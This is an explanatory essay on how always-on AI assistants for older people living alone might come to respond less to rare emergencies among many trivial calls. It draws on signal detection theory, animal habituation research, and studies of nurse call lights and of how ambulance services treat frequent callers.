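# Keeping AI assistants responsive to rare urgent calls among many trivial ones

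## What happens when one person calls an assistant all day and few calls are urgent?

An always-on assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that is available to one person all day. It answers questions, keeps track of appointments and medicines, and acts on events in the home or on the phone. Almost all the requests and events it handles are trivial, but very occasionally one is urgent. People in a similar position, such as nurses who answer call bells all shift, sometimes respond more slowly as unimportant calls accumulate. Whether assistants also slow down, and how to prevent it, matters most to people who have nobody else in the house.

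Some of those people already live with such devices. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, describes an 88-year-old man in Beacon, New York, who has had an ElliQ for about four years. ElliQ is a tabletop robot that starts conversations, suggests exercises and gives medication reminders. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes Robin, a language-model assistant that initiates check-ins, which researchers are installing in the apartments of older adults who live independently. In one emergency, reported by Fortune (2023), a widow fell in her TV room, and her ElliQ detected her call and dialled a neighbour, then her daughter in another state. The widow was shaken but unharmed.

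Suppose an 84-year-old woman lives alone with an AI assistant that receives 200 calls a day. A call is any request or event that reaches the assistant and may need a response, so a noise from the kitchen counts as well as a question. One call every 100 days is an emergency, meaning that delay risks serious and lasting harm. The rest are trivial calls, which could wait or go unanswered without serious harm. The base rate, the share of all calls that are emergencies, is therefore 1 in 20,000.

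| When | What reaches the assistant | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Day 12, 07:40 | "Is it bin day?" | Trivial |
| Day 12, 11:05 | "Help, I'm dying here, the remote's gone again" | Trivial, though it sounds alarming |
| Day 12, 14:30 | A crash in the kitchen, then humming | Trivial: a dropped pan |
| Day 12, 16:10 | A text from the pharmacy about a repeat prescription | Trivial |
| Day 63, 10:20 | "My arm's gone a bit funny, so I'll leave the crossword today" | Emergency: a possible stroke |

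The wording of these calls is a poor guide to their urgency. The complaint about the remote control contains both "help" and "dying", while the remark about the arm contains no alarming words. Sudden weakness in one arm is a common sign of stroke, and treatment works best early.

Language models have had trouble separating a message's wording from its substance. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages with typos, slang, dramatic phrases or uncertain language, without changing the clinical facts. According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the four models in the study became 7 to 9 percent more likely to advise patients to manage at home, and colourful language had the largest effect. In the team's follow-up work, the same changes did not affect human clinicians' accuracy.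 GPT-4 was among the models tested, so the size of the effect may well differ in current models.

### How realistic is 1 in 20,000?

Two hundred calls is more than most people would make by talking. An official of New York's Office for the Aging told Newsday that participants in the state's pilot interact with ElliQ an average of more than 30 times a day, six days a week. The example's emergencies are also too frequent. In *Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service for ≥ 75-year-olds*, Zoellick, Lech and colleagues (2025) followed 180 people in and around Berlin for a year and counted an average of 0.6 emergency medical contacts per person. The woman in the example has between three and four emergencies a year, about six times as many.

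The two exaggerations roughly cancel. Thirty interactions a day, six days a week, come to about 9,400 a year, and 0.6 emergencies among 9,400 calls is about 1 in 16,000. This estimate combines figures from an American pilot and a German study, and a contact with emergency services is not quite the same as an emergency call to an assistant, but it suggests the example is in roughly the right range.

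The Berlin participants had a pendant and sensors for emergencies only, yet the system produced 1,897 alarms. Half were accidental, and only 22 of the total, about 1 in 86, were real emergencies. *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses* counted 4,409 alarms from 216 older people in the Czech Republic. Just over 55 percent were accidental, and about 1 in 6 required the monitoring centre to intervene, which is a looser standard than a real emergency. Emergencies are a couple of hundred times rarer among calls to an assistant that also handles bin day and the crossword than they were among the Berlin alarms. Findings about people who answer alarms therefore come from settings where emergencies are much more common than in the example.

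### Hits, misses and false alarms

Triage means sorting calls by how urgently they need a response, which is a narrower job than working out what is wrong. For example, the prompt in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tells a model not to diagnose, and to put each patient's message into one of four classes, from self-care to emergency referral. Two classes are enough for the woman and her assistant to begin with.

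Treating the remark about her arm as an emergency is a hit, and responding to it by wishing her a restful morning is a miss. Calling an ambulance for the lost remote control would be a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of emergencies that the assistant treats as emergencies. It has to be reported separately from overall accuracy, which is close to meaningless when emergencies are this rare. An assistant that treated every call as trivial would be right 99.995 percent of the time (19,999 calls in 20,000) but have a hit rate of zero.

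Even an assistant that catches every emergency and wrongly raises the alarm on only one trivial call in 1,000 would produce about 20 false alarms and one real one over 100 days. If the alarms go to the woman's daughter, about 20 of the 21 she receives will be false, which puts her in much the same position as the nurse.

### How the assistant runs

The model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In the usual design, conversations do not alter the model, so it is the same on day 63 as on day 1 unless the company that makes it has updated it. The context, which is the text the model reads before each reply, does change from call to call.

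When the woman mentions her arm, the software around the model turns her speech into text and adds it to the context, which already holds the standing instructions, some notes about her, and the earlier calls with the assistant's answers. The model then writes either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as placing a phone call. The software carries out any request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again until the model writes a final reply. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Tools matter in an emergency because a reply such as "you should call an ambulance" does not help a woman who cannot reach the phone, even if it identifies the problem correctly.

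Context has a size limit, and 200 calls a day gradually fill it. When space runs short, the software uses compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation and a new context begins with the summary in place of the original. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose subtle details whose importance only becomes apparent later. For example, a summary of a quiet morning could easily leave out her remark at breakfast that her hand felt heavy. Compaction can also drop instructions. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant system, notes that after compaction the rules from the start of the session are no longer in the compressed history. If "ring my daughter first" was one of them, the software has to load it again.

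Anything an assistant must remember after a session ends has to be stored outside the context. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people reach through ordinary chat apps, keeps its memory in text files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, long-term notes load when a session starts, the assistant can search older daily notes, and the model remembers only what is saved to disk. Before compacting the context, OpenClaw runs a silent extra turn to remind the model to save what is important. It is less certain how well this works in daily use. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found memory across sessions "fairly unreliable" in its experiments with OpenClaw, but expected it to improve quickly.

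The assistant runs only when something wakes it, usually the woman speaking. It can also be woken by a heartbeat, a scheduled prompt to check whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a default check every 30 minutes, or 48 a day, nearly all of which find nothing. These checks run in the main conversation by default, though an owner can give them a fresh context.

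Half an hour is a long time to wait after a fall, which is the argument for event-driven wake-ups, where a signal from the home starts the assistant at once. *DESAMO* (2025), a design for older people's homes, comes close to this. It records short stretches of sound at regular intervals and passes each one to a model that handles audio directly. If the model outputs a label such as "fall" or "help", the system sounds an alarm or notifies a caregiver.

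Listening for events matters because people do not always call for help in an emergency. *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor* followed people over 90 and recorded 141 falls in which the person was alone, could not get up and had some form of call alarm. In 113 of these falls, the person did not use the alarm. Thirty-eight of the 141 led to more than an hour on the floor. An assistant that only answers when spoken to would miss the falls in which no one called, and its record of answered calls would not show them.

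### Three ways to fail the same call

The simplest failure on day 63 would be for the assistant not to recognise the remark about the arm as a sign of an emergency. It would treat the remark as a comment about a crossword and reply with sympathy. This is a miss in the strict sense, and a better model or better instructions might prevent it.

The assistant can also recognise the emergency and let it wait. The model might rank the call correctly, but the phone call to the daughter goes behind a long grocery order already in progress. A call can also wait before any model has read it. According to OpenClaw's *Command queue*, when a message arrives while the assistant is busy, the software by default feeds it into the current work once the tools already running have finished. If that is impossible, the message waits until the work ends. In either case, the typing indicator appears immediately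 on channels that support it, so the woman would see signs of a reply while her message was still in the queue.

The assistant may also recognise the emergency and act promptly, but its reply never reaches anyone. The daughter's phone may be on silent, or the alert may go to a chat account that nobody opens any more. Scheduled checks make this failure harder to notice. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that when a heartbeat (a scheduled check) in OpenClaw and similar systems finishes without an alert, the user sees nothing. The user therefore can't tell whether a check found nothing or its warning was lost on the way.

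Deployed assistants have also lost urgent messages in other ways. These three are worth separating because they need different fixes. A more capable model doesn't help when a message is waiting in a queue or the phone is on silent, and both cases would count as successes in a hit rate that measures only the model's judgement.

### How the machine differs from a nurse

A model does not get tired the way a nurse does near the end of a double shift. Given the same context, it is as likely to answer well at three in the morning as at noon. It can also run in several copies at once. Anthropic describes sub-agents, which are additional runs of a model that each handle one task in a clean context and return a short result. One copy could chat with the caller about the crossword while another read each new call without the history of trivial ones. But the second copy would not know that she says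 she is dying whenever she can't find the remote, or that she had a small stroke last year.

The copy that has the history reads its own past answers, and there is good evidence that these influence the next one. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 real conversations. A judge model flagged 14.3 percent of the replies because an error or habit had carried over from an earlier answer. Most often, the assistant had continued its earlier approach and ignored part of a new instruction. For the three most common kinds of carry-over, the researchers then replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. Every flagged case of these kinds disappeared, so the cause was the content of the earlier answers, not the length of the conversation.

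Models do not always repeat earlier answers that they can see. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) gave models a medical allocation problem, then added information about the patients. Three of the four models tended to change their answer when their previous one was visible, and typically did not when it was hidden. The fourth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, tended to keep its first answer when it was visible. Neither experiment involved a long run of trivial calls followed by an emergency, so it is only a reasonable guess from Huang and colleagues' result that 199 calm replies would make the next one more likely to be calm. Whether such an effect would count as habituation (a response that weakens because a stimulus is repeated) depends on what else could explain it.

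Assistants that start conversations can also learn from being turned down. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examined the code of open-source AI companions. One, Leon, uses a model to check whether the user has declined a suggestion. If so, Leon updates its rules for holding suggestions back and waits longer before making another. Alibaba's phone agent, described in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), turns notifications into possible tasks, then proposes each one at once, puts it on a passive to-do list or suppresses it. It records when people reject or ignore a proposal and adjusts the value and timing of later ones.

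Backing off is good manners when the assistant is only suggesting a stretch. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the man in Beacon sometimes tells his ElliQ to leave him alone for a while, and people would soon stop using a device that ignored such requests. But if the woman has dismissed forty suggestions to stretch, the software may also hold back a question about why she has not moved since breakfast. Neither source reports such a case, and a program that handled safety check-ins separately from ordinary suggestions would avoid it.

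## What is habituation, and when is a weaker response a reasonable bet?

A response can fade for several reasons, some of them sensible, so the woman's assistant would not necessarily have habituated if it answered her 200th call of the day less urgently than her first. *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* (Davis and Egger) introduces habituation with a cat and a bell. The cat turns its head at the first ring. As the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far, until it hardly reacts. If a mouse then runs past and the bell rings again, the cat may turn towards the sound once more.

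The cat stopped turning because something between hearing and moving has changed, and the change affects only its response to the bell. The cat is still able to turn, since the bell can make it do so after the mouse has gone by. It can also still hear the bell, because the early parts of its auditory system show the same electrical activity as they did at the first ring.

### The tests for habituation

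In 1966, Thompson and Spencer reviewed the animal research and listed nine features of habituation, which other researchers adopted as a working definition. Rankin et al. updated the list in *Habituation revisited* in 2009, after a meeting of researchers who study habituation in many species. They kept most of the nine features nearly unchanged and added a tenth, on long-lasting habituation.

A habituated response returns, at least in part, if the stimulus stops for a while. It then fades faster when the stimulus resumes. Recovery takes longer if the stimulus continued long after the response had disappeared.

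A novel event can also bring the response back, as the mouse did, but it usually has to be strong. In Stahlman et al. (2011), crabs had stopped withdrawing from a visual predator. A 10-second noise at 89 decibels made no significant difference, but a 50-second noise at 95 decibels restored the withdrawal. When the same event is repeated, it restores less and less of the response.

Habituation is also fairly specific to the stimulus. An animal that ignores one tone will respond to a different one, and more strongly the less similar the two tones are. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that animals sometimes habituate to a stimulus only in the place or situation where they met it.

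The response also fades faster when the stimulus is more frequent or weaker, and a very strong stimulus may produce no visible fading. But when Davis and Wagner exposed animals to strong or weak tones in 1968 and then tested all of them at the same intensity, the response had dropped more in the animals that had heard the strong tones. The usual explanation, which Groves and Thompson proposed in 1970, is that strong stimuli also trigger sensitization, a temporary increase in responding that hides the habituation. A responder that still jumps at every loud alarm may therefore have habituated more than it appears to.

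### What else makes a response fade

Three other causes can look like habituation from outside.

| Cause | What weakens | What should bring the response back |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus and others like it | A pause, or a novel event |
| Fatigue | Anything that uses the tired muscles or the tired mind | Rest |
| Decline on a long watch | Detection of rare targets | A break from the task |
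| Learned distrust | The response to one source, or one kind of report | Evidence that the source was right |

The standard example of decline on a long watch is Mackworth's 1948 experiment, in which people monitored a clock hand for rare irregular movements and detected fewer of them as time went on. This pattern differs from a cat ignoring a bell, because the events people missed had hardly been repeated. The decline can also happen quickly. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, describe a task in which most images stay on a screen for 800 milliseconds and about one in ten stays for 1,120. People have to spot the longer ones, and their performance drops within three minutes.

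Learned distrust is a belief about the caller. A neighbour who has answered ten false calls for help may ignore the eleventh despite being able to hear it. A loud bang might restore a habituated response, but it would give the neighbour no reason to trust the caller again. The neighbour would still run to help somebody else who shouted the same words.

Language models can have too little of this kind of distrust. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models tasks such as choosing a safe deal among online listings, with an adviser commenting on each decision. Bad advice cut the models' success rate by about 41 percentage points on average. Yet when asked to rate the advised actions, the models could generally tell harmful advice from helpful. The researchers then added software that keeps a running estimate of how useful an adviser has been,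 which recovered much of the lost performance. The experiment tested trust rather than habituation, because it included no stream of trivial calls.

### Telling emergencies apart, and deciding when to act

Signal detection theory separates two factors that a hit rate combines. Discrimination is how well a responder can tell emergencies from trivial calls, and the response threshold is how much evidence it needs before treating a call as an emergency.

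Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, describes two people trying to recognise faces they have seen before. Person A correctly recognises 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16 percent of the new ones. Person B recognises 98 percent of the old faces but also half of the new ones. They tell old faces from new equally well, but B says "old" on weaker evidence, so A's memory looks better on overall accuracy and B's looks better on hit rate alone.

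The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate here is the share of new faces that a person calls old. The function z converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations. So d′ is 1 − (−1) for A and about 2 − 0 for B, which is about 2 for both.

The same distinction applies to a hit rate that falls over time. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that researchers have often read such a fall as failing attention, when a stricter threshold would also produce it. False alarms can show which explanation is right, because they increase when discrimination gets worse and decrease when the threshold gets stricter. This test fails if there were almost no false alarms to begin with, as with an assistant that raises the alarm once a year, because their number cannot fall any further.

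### Where should the threshold be?

A strict threshold for responding is sometimes the right one. According to *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014), the best threshold depends on the benefit or harm of each outcome, the base rate, and how similar targets and non-targets look. It should be stricter when targets are rare or false alarms are more harmful, and looser when misses are more harmful. The best threshold is not always the most accurate one. In one of the paper's simulations, a false alarm lost 15 points and a miss lost only one. The most accurate threshold was right 84 percent of the time and earned 7.1 points per decision, while a stricter one was right 82 percent of the time but earned 7.5 points.

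For an assistant that may be called in an emergency, by contrast, a miss does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose it does 1,000 times as much, and let p be the chance that a particular call is an emergency. If a false alarm does one unit of harm, ignoring the call does 1,000 × p units on average, and responding does 1 − p. Responding is the better choice whenever the odds of an emergency are better than 1 to 1,000.

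In the running example, the odds that a call is an emergency are 1 to 19,999 before the assistant knows what it contains. Once the assistant knows the content, the new odds are the starting odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that content is in an emergency call than in a trivial one. The odds reach 1 to 1,000 when the likelihood ratio is about 20. If the woman made only 20 calls a day but had the same number of emergencies as before, the starting odds would be 1 to 1,999, and a ratio of about 2 would be enough to reach 1 to 1,000.

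A required ratio of 20 is low. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tools that predict which defendants will commit violent offences if a court releases them. If 3 percent of defendants would do so, a "high risk" label needs a ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time. The woman's assistant would need a ratio of 19,999 to be right that often. It can act at 20 only because, in the example, missing an urgent call is bad enough to justify a great many false alarms.

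In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) makes the same point about evolved defences such as panic. If fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. An animal that flees at that threshold is behaving sensibly, even though 99 in 100 of its flights are false alarms.

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption and can't be calculated. Scurich (2022), writing about airport security, calls the acceptable trade-off between the two kinds of error a subjective value judgment. The threshold depends on both that trade-off and the base rate, as Kaivanto and Steel (2019) argue in a discussion of scientific evidence.

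The base rate matters less when the assistant is better at discriminating emergencies from trivial calls. Suppose it sorts calls with a d′ of 2, like the people in Wixted's example, and the evidence follows the same bell curves. Using the best threshold for each call volume, it would catch about 74 percent of emergencies with 20 calls a day, but only 31 percent with 200 similar calls a day. With a d′ of 4, those figures would be 97 and 89 percent. A responder with mediocre discrimination can therefore miss most emergencies even with the best possible threshold.

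Telling such a responder to be more careful would only move its threshold. Similarly, Pollanen proves that rescaling risk scores to make their stated probabilities more accurate does not help a tool separate dangerous cases from harmless ones.

### Why requests for music should not matter

The extra 180 calls often differ from the first 20, although the last comparison assumed they were much alike. For example, the woman might make ten times as many calls because she has discovered that the assistant can play music.

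Suppose there are a emergencies and b trivial calls a day. Let f(x) be the chance that an emergency has content x, and g(x) the chance that a trivial call does. When a call with content x arrives, the chance that it is an emergency is:

P(emergency given x) = a f(x) / (a f(x) + b g(x))

The numerator is the number of emergencies a day with content x. The denominator is that number plus the number of trivial calls a day with the same content. Calls with other content do not appear in the formula.

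If x is a report of chest pain, a thousand more requests for music don't change the answer. They increase b, the number of trivial calls, but reduce g(x), the share of trivial calls that mention chest pain, by the same factor, so b g(x) stays the same. False reports of chest pain do change the answer, because they increase b g(x).

The table shows some worked examples, assuming that one emergency in ten begins with a report of chest pain, or one real report every 1,000 days.

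| Trivial calls | False reports of chest pain | Likelihood ratio of a report | Ratio needed to act | Chance that a report is an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 a day | One every 200 days | 400 | 2 | 1 in 6 |
| About 200 a day, the extra ones all for music | One every 200 days | 4,000 | 20 | 1 in 6 |
| About 200 a day | One a week | 140 | 20 | 1 in 144 |
| About 200 a day | One a day | 20 | 20 | 1 in 1,001 |

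In the second row, the ratio needed to act has risen tenfold, as calculated earlier. But the likelihood ratio of a report of chest pain has also risen tenfold, because such reports are now a smaller share of her trivial calls, so the two changes cancel. If a responder accounted only for the first change, the calls about songs would make it stricter about every call, including reports of chest pain.

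That mistake is general discounting, which means responding less to every call because most calls have been trivial. The reasonable alternative is content-specific updating, which means responding less only to the kinds of call that have turned out to be trivial. Even with content-specific updating, it takes a long time in this example before ignoring chest pain is justified. The last row, where responding only just breaks even, requires a false report every day.

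General discounting makes sense when a responder has to react before learning what a call contains. If a call bell makes the same sound for a heart attack and a glass of water, x can take only one value. Both f(x) and g(x) are then 1, the formula reduces to a / (a + b), and every request for water lowers the probability that the next ring is an emergency. This reasoning does not apply to an assistant that reads each call before deciding how to treat it.

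### Is habituation itself a reasonable bet?

Habituation is specific to the stimulus, so it looks more like learning about one kind of signal than like discounting all signals. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, argues that it can be the best available policy. The plant *Mimosa* closes its leaflets when touched and loses time for photosynthesis while they are closed, so in the rain it does better to reopen them even though drops keep hitting it.

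In Gershman's model, an organism receives noisy signals and estimates the strength of whatever is causing them. Its response equals the probability that the true strength is above a danger threshold:

response = Φ((estimate − danger threshold) / uncertainty)

Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. If the estimate is 0.3 below the danger threshold and the uncertainty is 0.6, the response is about 31 percent. If further mild signals do not change the estimate but reduce the uncertainty to 0.2, the response falls to about 7 percent. When signals are above the danger threshold, the response grows with repetition. The model reproduces most of the listed features, including recovery after a pause and the effect of a novel event.

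The result depends on the assumption that danger changes smoothly, so a calm recent past is good evidence of a calm present. When Gershman changed the simulation so that each moment was almost independent of the last, the habituation disappeared. The assumption fits rain better than medical emergencies, many of which are abrupt. A quiet morning is poor evidence about whether the woman will have a stroke at noon, so under this model her assistant would have less reason to habituate than *Mimosa* does.

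### Vague calls, exaggeration and repeated false reports

The argument about music holds only if the extra trivial calls never look like x, but vague calls often do. Suppose one emergency in five begins with a remark like "I don't feel right today", and such an emergency happens once every 500 days. If the woman also says this every other day for no serious reason, about 1 in 250 such remarks is an emergency, which is still well worth acting on. If she starts chatting with the assistant all day and says it five times a day, the figure drops to about 1 in 2,500, and the extra trivial calls have legitimately weakened the case for responding. A television can have the same effect if the microphone picks up patients in hospital dramas.

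The assistant can, however, clarify a vague call by asking a question such as "Can you lift both arms?" This replaces one ambiguous x with two clearer ones, and the resulting second call may have a very different likelihood ratio from the first.

Exaggeration is a slightly different problem. The woman says she is dying when she loses the remote control, so "dying" is nearly as common in her trivial calls as it would be in a real emergency. The word's likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it should have little effect in either direction. "I'm dying, my chest hurts" should therefore get about the same response as "my chest hurts". Treating it as less serious because of who is speaking would be a mistake, unless she uses the word less when something is wrong. She might, given how calmly she mentioned her arm on day 63, but a single remark is weak evidence.

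When a caller exaggerates, the assistant still loses a clue that would have been useful with another caller. Pollanen proves something similar with a simplified model of risk scores. If heavy policing leaves more marks on the records of people who would not go on to offend, those marks distinguish them less well from people who would, and the best achievable likelihood ratio falls.

It is less clear how far distrust should spread. If the woman has repeatedly reported chest pain that turned out to be nothing, should the assistant also doubt her when she says she can't breathe? Some doubt is reasonable, because a person who misjudges one symptom may well misjudge a similar one. In Gershman's model, too, learning about one stimulus carries over to others in proportion to their similarity. The assistant has much less reason to doubt her if she reports smoke in the kitchen.

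The hardest case is a real emergency that looks exactly like a long series of false ones. With one false report of chest pain a day, a real one arrives after roughly 1,000 false ones, and a responder that ignores them all will miss it. Ignoring them is an even bet if, as assumed, 1,000 false alarms do as much harm as one miss. The woman's daughter might reply that 1,000 wasted phone calls are worth making to save her mother's life. She would then be disagreeing with the assumed ratio, and the threshold should be lower. A less disruptive response, such as asking a few questions before any phone call, would also change the bet.

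Few callers will produce a record that long, and a shorter one proves little. Suppose the assistant knew nothing about chest pain except that the woman's last n reports were all false. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, puts the chance that her next report is real at 1 in n + 2. After 30 false reports, the chance is still about 3 percent, roughly 30 times the level at which responding is worthwhile. It would take about 1,000 false reports in a row to bring the chance down to that level, 1 in 1,000.

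The woman's own history is also lopsided. Within a few weeks, the assistant can learn from it what her trivial calls are like, which is g(x). But she has only three or four emergencies a year, so the assistant can learn little about what those are like, which is f(x). It needs to get f(x) from general medical knowledge, because her history would contain no example of a stroke until she had one.

Some reports in that history that seem false may have been real. If her arm goes numb and recovers within the hour, she may have had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage that often comes before a stroke. An assistant that recorded the episode as a false report would give less weight to her next report, which could be about the stroke itself.

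## How do nurses and dispatchers respond to people who call often?

A hospital call light comes close to the one case in which it is reasonable to discount every call. On the Michigan wards that Tzeng and Yin (2009) studied in *Relationship between call light use and response time and inpatient falls*, every call from a patient's room made the same beep at the nurses' station and lit the same light beside the door. A nurse had to go into the room or ask over the intercom to find out how urgent the call was.

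Tzeng (*Perspectives of staff nurses…*, 2010) surveyed nurses and nurse aides at four hospitals in the American Midwest about patients' calls. The 808 who replied estimated that they each answered about 6.5 calls an hour, or roughly 52 in an eight-hour shift, and that patients waited a little under four minutes for a response. Patients most often wanted the toilet, pain medication or help with a drip. Only 49 percent of the staff thought most calls mattered to patients' safety, and 53 percent said answering calls kept them from the critical parts of their job. Even so, 77 percent thought patients had meaningful reasons for most calls.

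About two-thirds of the staff listed extremely urgent medical problems among the reasons patients call, but only 1.5 percent ranked them as the most common reason. The 1.5 percent is a share of staff, not of calls, so it can't be used as a base rate for extremely urgent calls.

These findings rest on staff members' recall and opinions. Nobody timed the calls, the questionnaire did not ask how quickly staff answered different kinds of call, and 65 percent of the staff who received it did not return it. A nurse who thinks most calls are unimportant may still respond quickly to an important one. Staff who had worked on hospital wards for longer were more likely to find calls meaningful, which is some evidence against habituation. If years of minor requests led staff to take calls less seriously, the opposite would be more likely. But nurses who found the calls pointless may have left the job,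 which would produce the same pattern.

### Do slower answers lead to more falls?

Call-light systems log how long each light stays on, so researchers can compare response times with hospital fall records without relying on anyone's memory. Tzeng and Yin did this for four units of one hospital over 72 weeks and found slightly fewer falls in weeks when answers were slower (r = −0.15, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). They had expected more falls in those weeks, because patients who tire of waiting may get up alone.

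Their suggested explanation is that nurses often dealt with the patient's problem first and switched off the light afterwards. A long "response time" could then mean the nurse had spent a long time at the bedside, which might well prevent falls. The logging system could not distinguish a light switched off on arrival from one left on until the work was done.

A larger study by Tzeng, Titler and colleagues (2012), *The contribution of staff call light response time to fall and injurious fall rates*, found the opposite. In 1,063 monthly records from 28 units in four hospitals, slower responses to call lights went with more falls and more injuries from falls, after adjustment for staffing, patients' ages and several other factors. The data probably include the hospital from the earlier study, since one of the four is a community hospital with four units whose records start in the same month.

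The 2012 result deserves only a little more weight for its size and adjustments. Response time explained just an additional 2 percent of the variation in falls and 1 percent of the variation in injuries. The analysis also treated each month's record as independent, although many records came from the same unit. Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that this made the significance tests too sensitive, and that a correct analysis might find no significant effect. The timing data also look odd. The average response took about three minutes at three of the hospitals and more than 17 minutes at the fourth, which suggests that some lights stayed on for reasons unrelated to how quickly staff came.

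The main problem is that both studies compare averages for whole units, which better statistics would not fix. A unit that answers slowly and has many falls may have too few nurses or frailer patients. The averages also don't show whether the patients who fell had rung, or whether they were still waiting. In both studies, units had fewer injuries from falls when patients rang more. One possible reason is that confused patients, who are among the most likely to fall, are also the least likely to use the button.

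Average response times also hide slow responses to emergencies almost completely. Suppose one call in 1,000 is an emergency, and nurses have become so used to trivial calls that they take ten minutes to answer the emergency instead of one. The average response time would rise by about half a second.

Tzeng and Yin found that answers were slower in weeks with more calls (r = 0.37), as we would expect if nurses had become habituated. But a nurse can't be at two bedsides at once, so calls would wait longer in busy weeks even without habituation. The surgical unit, where patients called most, also didn't show the pattern.

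### Would fewer calls help?

Nurses could try to make most trivial calls unnecessary. Meade, Bursell and Ketelsen (2006) tested this in *Effects of nursing rounds*, which covered 27 units in 14 American hospitals. After two weeks of only recording what happened, nursing staff spent four weeks visiting patients every hour or every two hours and carrying out a set list of actions. Patients then used the call light significantly less, fell less often and were more satisfied. According to Tzeng and Yin's summary, patients called less for every kind of reason, and the significant reduction in falls came with hourly rounds.

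This study was an experiment, but the researchers did not assign units to groups at random. It is better evidence than a correlation between averages, though the groups may have differed from the start. Four weeks is also too short to show whether staff keep up the rounds once the novelty has worn off. Chance matters too, because falls are rare. At the rate in the 2012 study, about 4 per 1,000 patient-days, a unit with 25 patients would have only about three falls in four weeks.

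The study did not measure how fast nurses answered emergencies, so even if the effect is real, it does not show that nurses respond better to urgent calls when there are fewer trivial ones. A nurse who looks in every hour can take an unsteady patient to the toilet before the patient tries to go alone, which would prevent falls regardless of how nurses responded to the call light.

Tzeng and Yin also question whether hospitals should aim for fewer calls, because more calls were associated with fewer injuries. The same worry applies to the woman and her assistant. A weekly reminder about bin day would prevent one trivial call, which seems harmless. But if the assistant made her feel she was calling too much, she might not mention her arm either.

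### Sending one nurse to each call

The call system at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium had a different weakness. When a patient pressed the button, every nurse in the group received the call on a beeper or phone, with no indication of how urgent it was. Each nurse could carry on working and assume a colleague would go. If nobody came, the system repeated the call after three minutes.

*An ontology-based nurse call management system (oNCS) with probabilistic priority assessment* (Ongenae, Myny and colleagues, 2011) describes a replacement nurse call system that sends each call to one nurse. The system first estimates how likely the patient is to be at high, medium or low risk, using risk factors such as diabetes, heart disease or a recent stay in intensive care. It combines this estimate with the type of call to choose one of seven priority levels. It then looks for a suitable nurse,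 starting with the one responsible for the patient and considering each nurse's location and whether their current work has a lower priority. If the chosen nurse does not accept an ordinary call in time, the system selects another.

The researchers compared the two systems in a computer simulation of a 26-bed department. With the new system, a nurse reached the bedside within 45 seconds for 90 percent of ordinary calls, compared with 66 percent under the old system, which took five minutes to reach 90 percent. For most top-priority calls, a nurse arrived within 45 seconds under the new system, and the slowest response took eight minutes. The old system resent some top-priority calls up to four times before anyone arrived, which means waits of up to about 12 minutes.

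Those 12 minutes are not evidence of habituation, because the simulated nurses could not habituate. They decided at random whether to interrupt their work for a call with no priority attached, but always went when the new system gave a call a higher priority than their current task. Some of the improvement therefore follows from how the researchers assumed nurses would behave. Experts supplied the probabilities used to set the priorities, and no hospital had used the system when the paper appeared.

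The system knew only the patient's risk factors and the type of call, not what had just happened to the patient, so a "top priority" call was not necessarily an emergency. A patient with heart disease who wanted a blanket could outrank a healthier patient who had just started to bleed. Real nurses would notice such mistakes and might come to trust the priorities less.

The design is more convincing in making one named person responsible for each call. Ongenae and colleagues remark that nurses were used to ignoring calls because several of them received each one. This kind of neglect can occur even when nobody has grown tired of calls, and it could happen in a family. If the woman's assistant sends the same alert to her daughter, her son and a neighbour, each may assume that another is already on the way.

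### How staff treat frequent callers

Nurses on a ward answer many patients who each call a few times a day. One person who calls constantly is more like a frequent caller, someone who repeatedly contacts an emergency or crisis line. According to *Disparities between two possible thresholds for frequent contacts…*, researchers could set the threshold for "frequent" anywhere from 4 to 120 calls a year. British ambulance services long used a threshold of five calls in a month or 12 in three months. All of these thresholds are far below the woman's 200 calls a day.

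Ambulance services often decide in advance to respond differently to people who call often. Snooks, Khanom and colleagues (2019), in *What are emergency ambulance services doing to meet the needs of people…*, surveyed the 13 British services, and 12 replied. Most flagged frequent callers in the dispatch system so that staff would recognise their next call. In many areas, the service wrote to the caller suggesting a visit to the family doctor, and might pass later calls to a clinician for telephone advice before sending an ambulance. One service could ask people to sign an "Acceptable Behaviour Contract". As a last resort, it could adopt a "restricted send" policy, sending an ambulance only for a life-threatening condition, or refer the caller to the police. None of the services reported formally evaluating what they were doing.

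A restricted-send policy raises the threshold for responding to one particular person. It is only as safe as the call handler's ability to tell over the phone when that person's condition is life-threatening.

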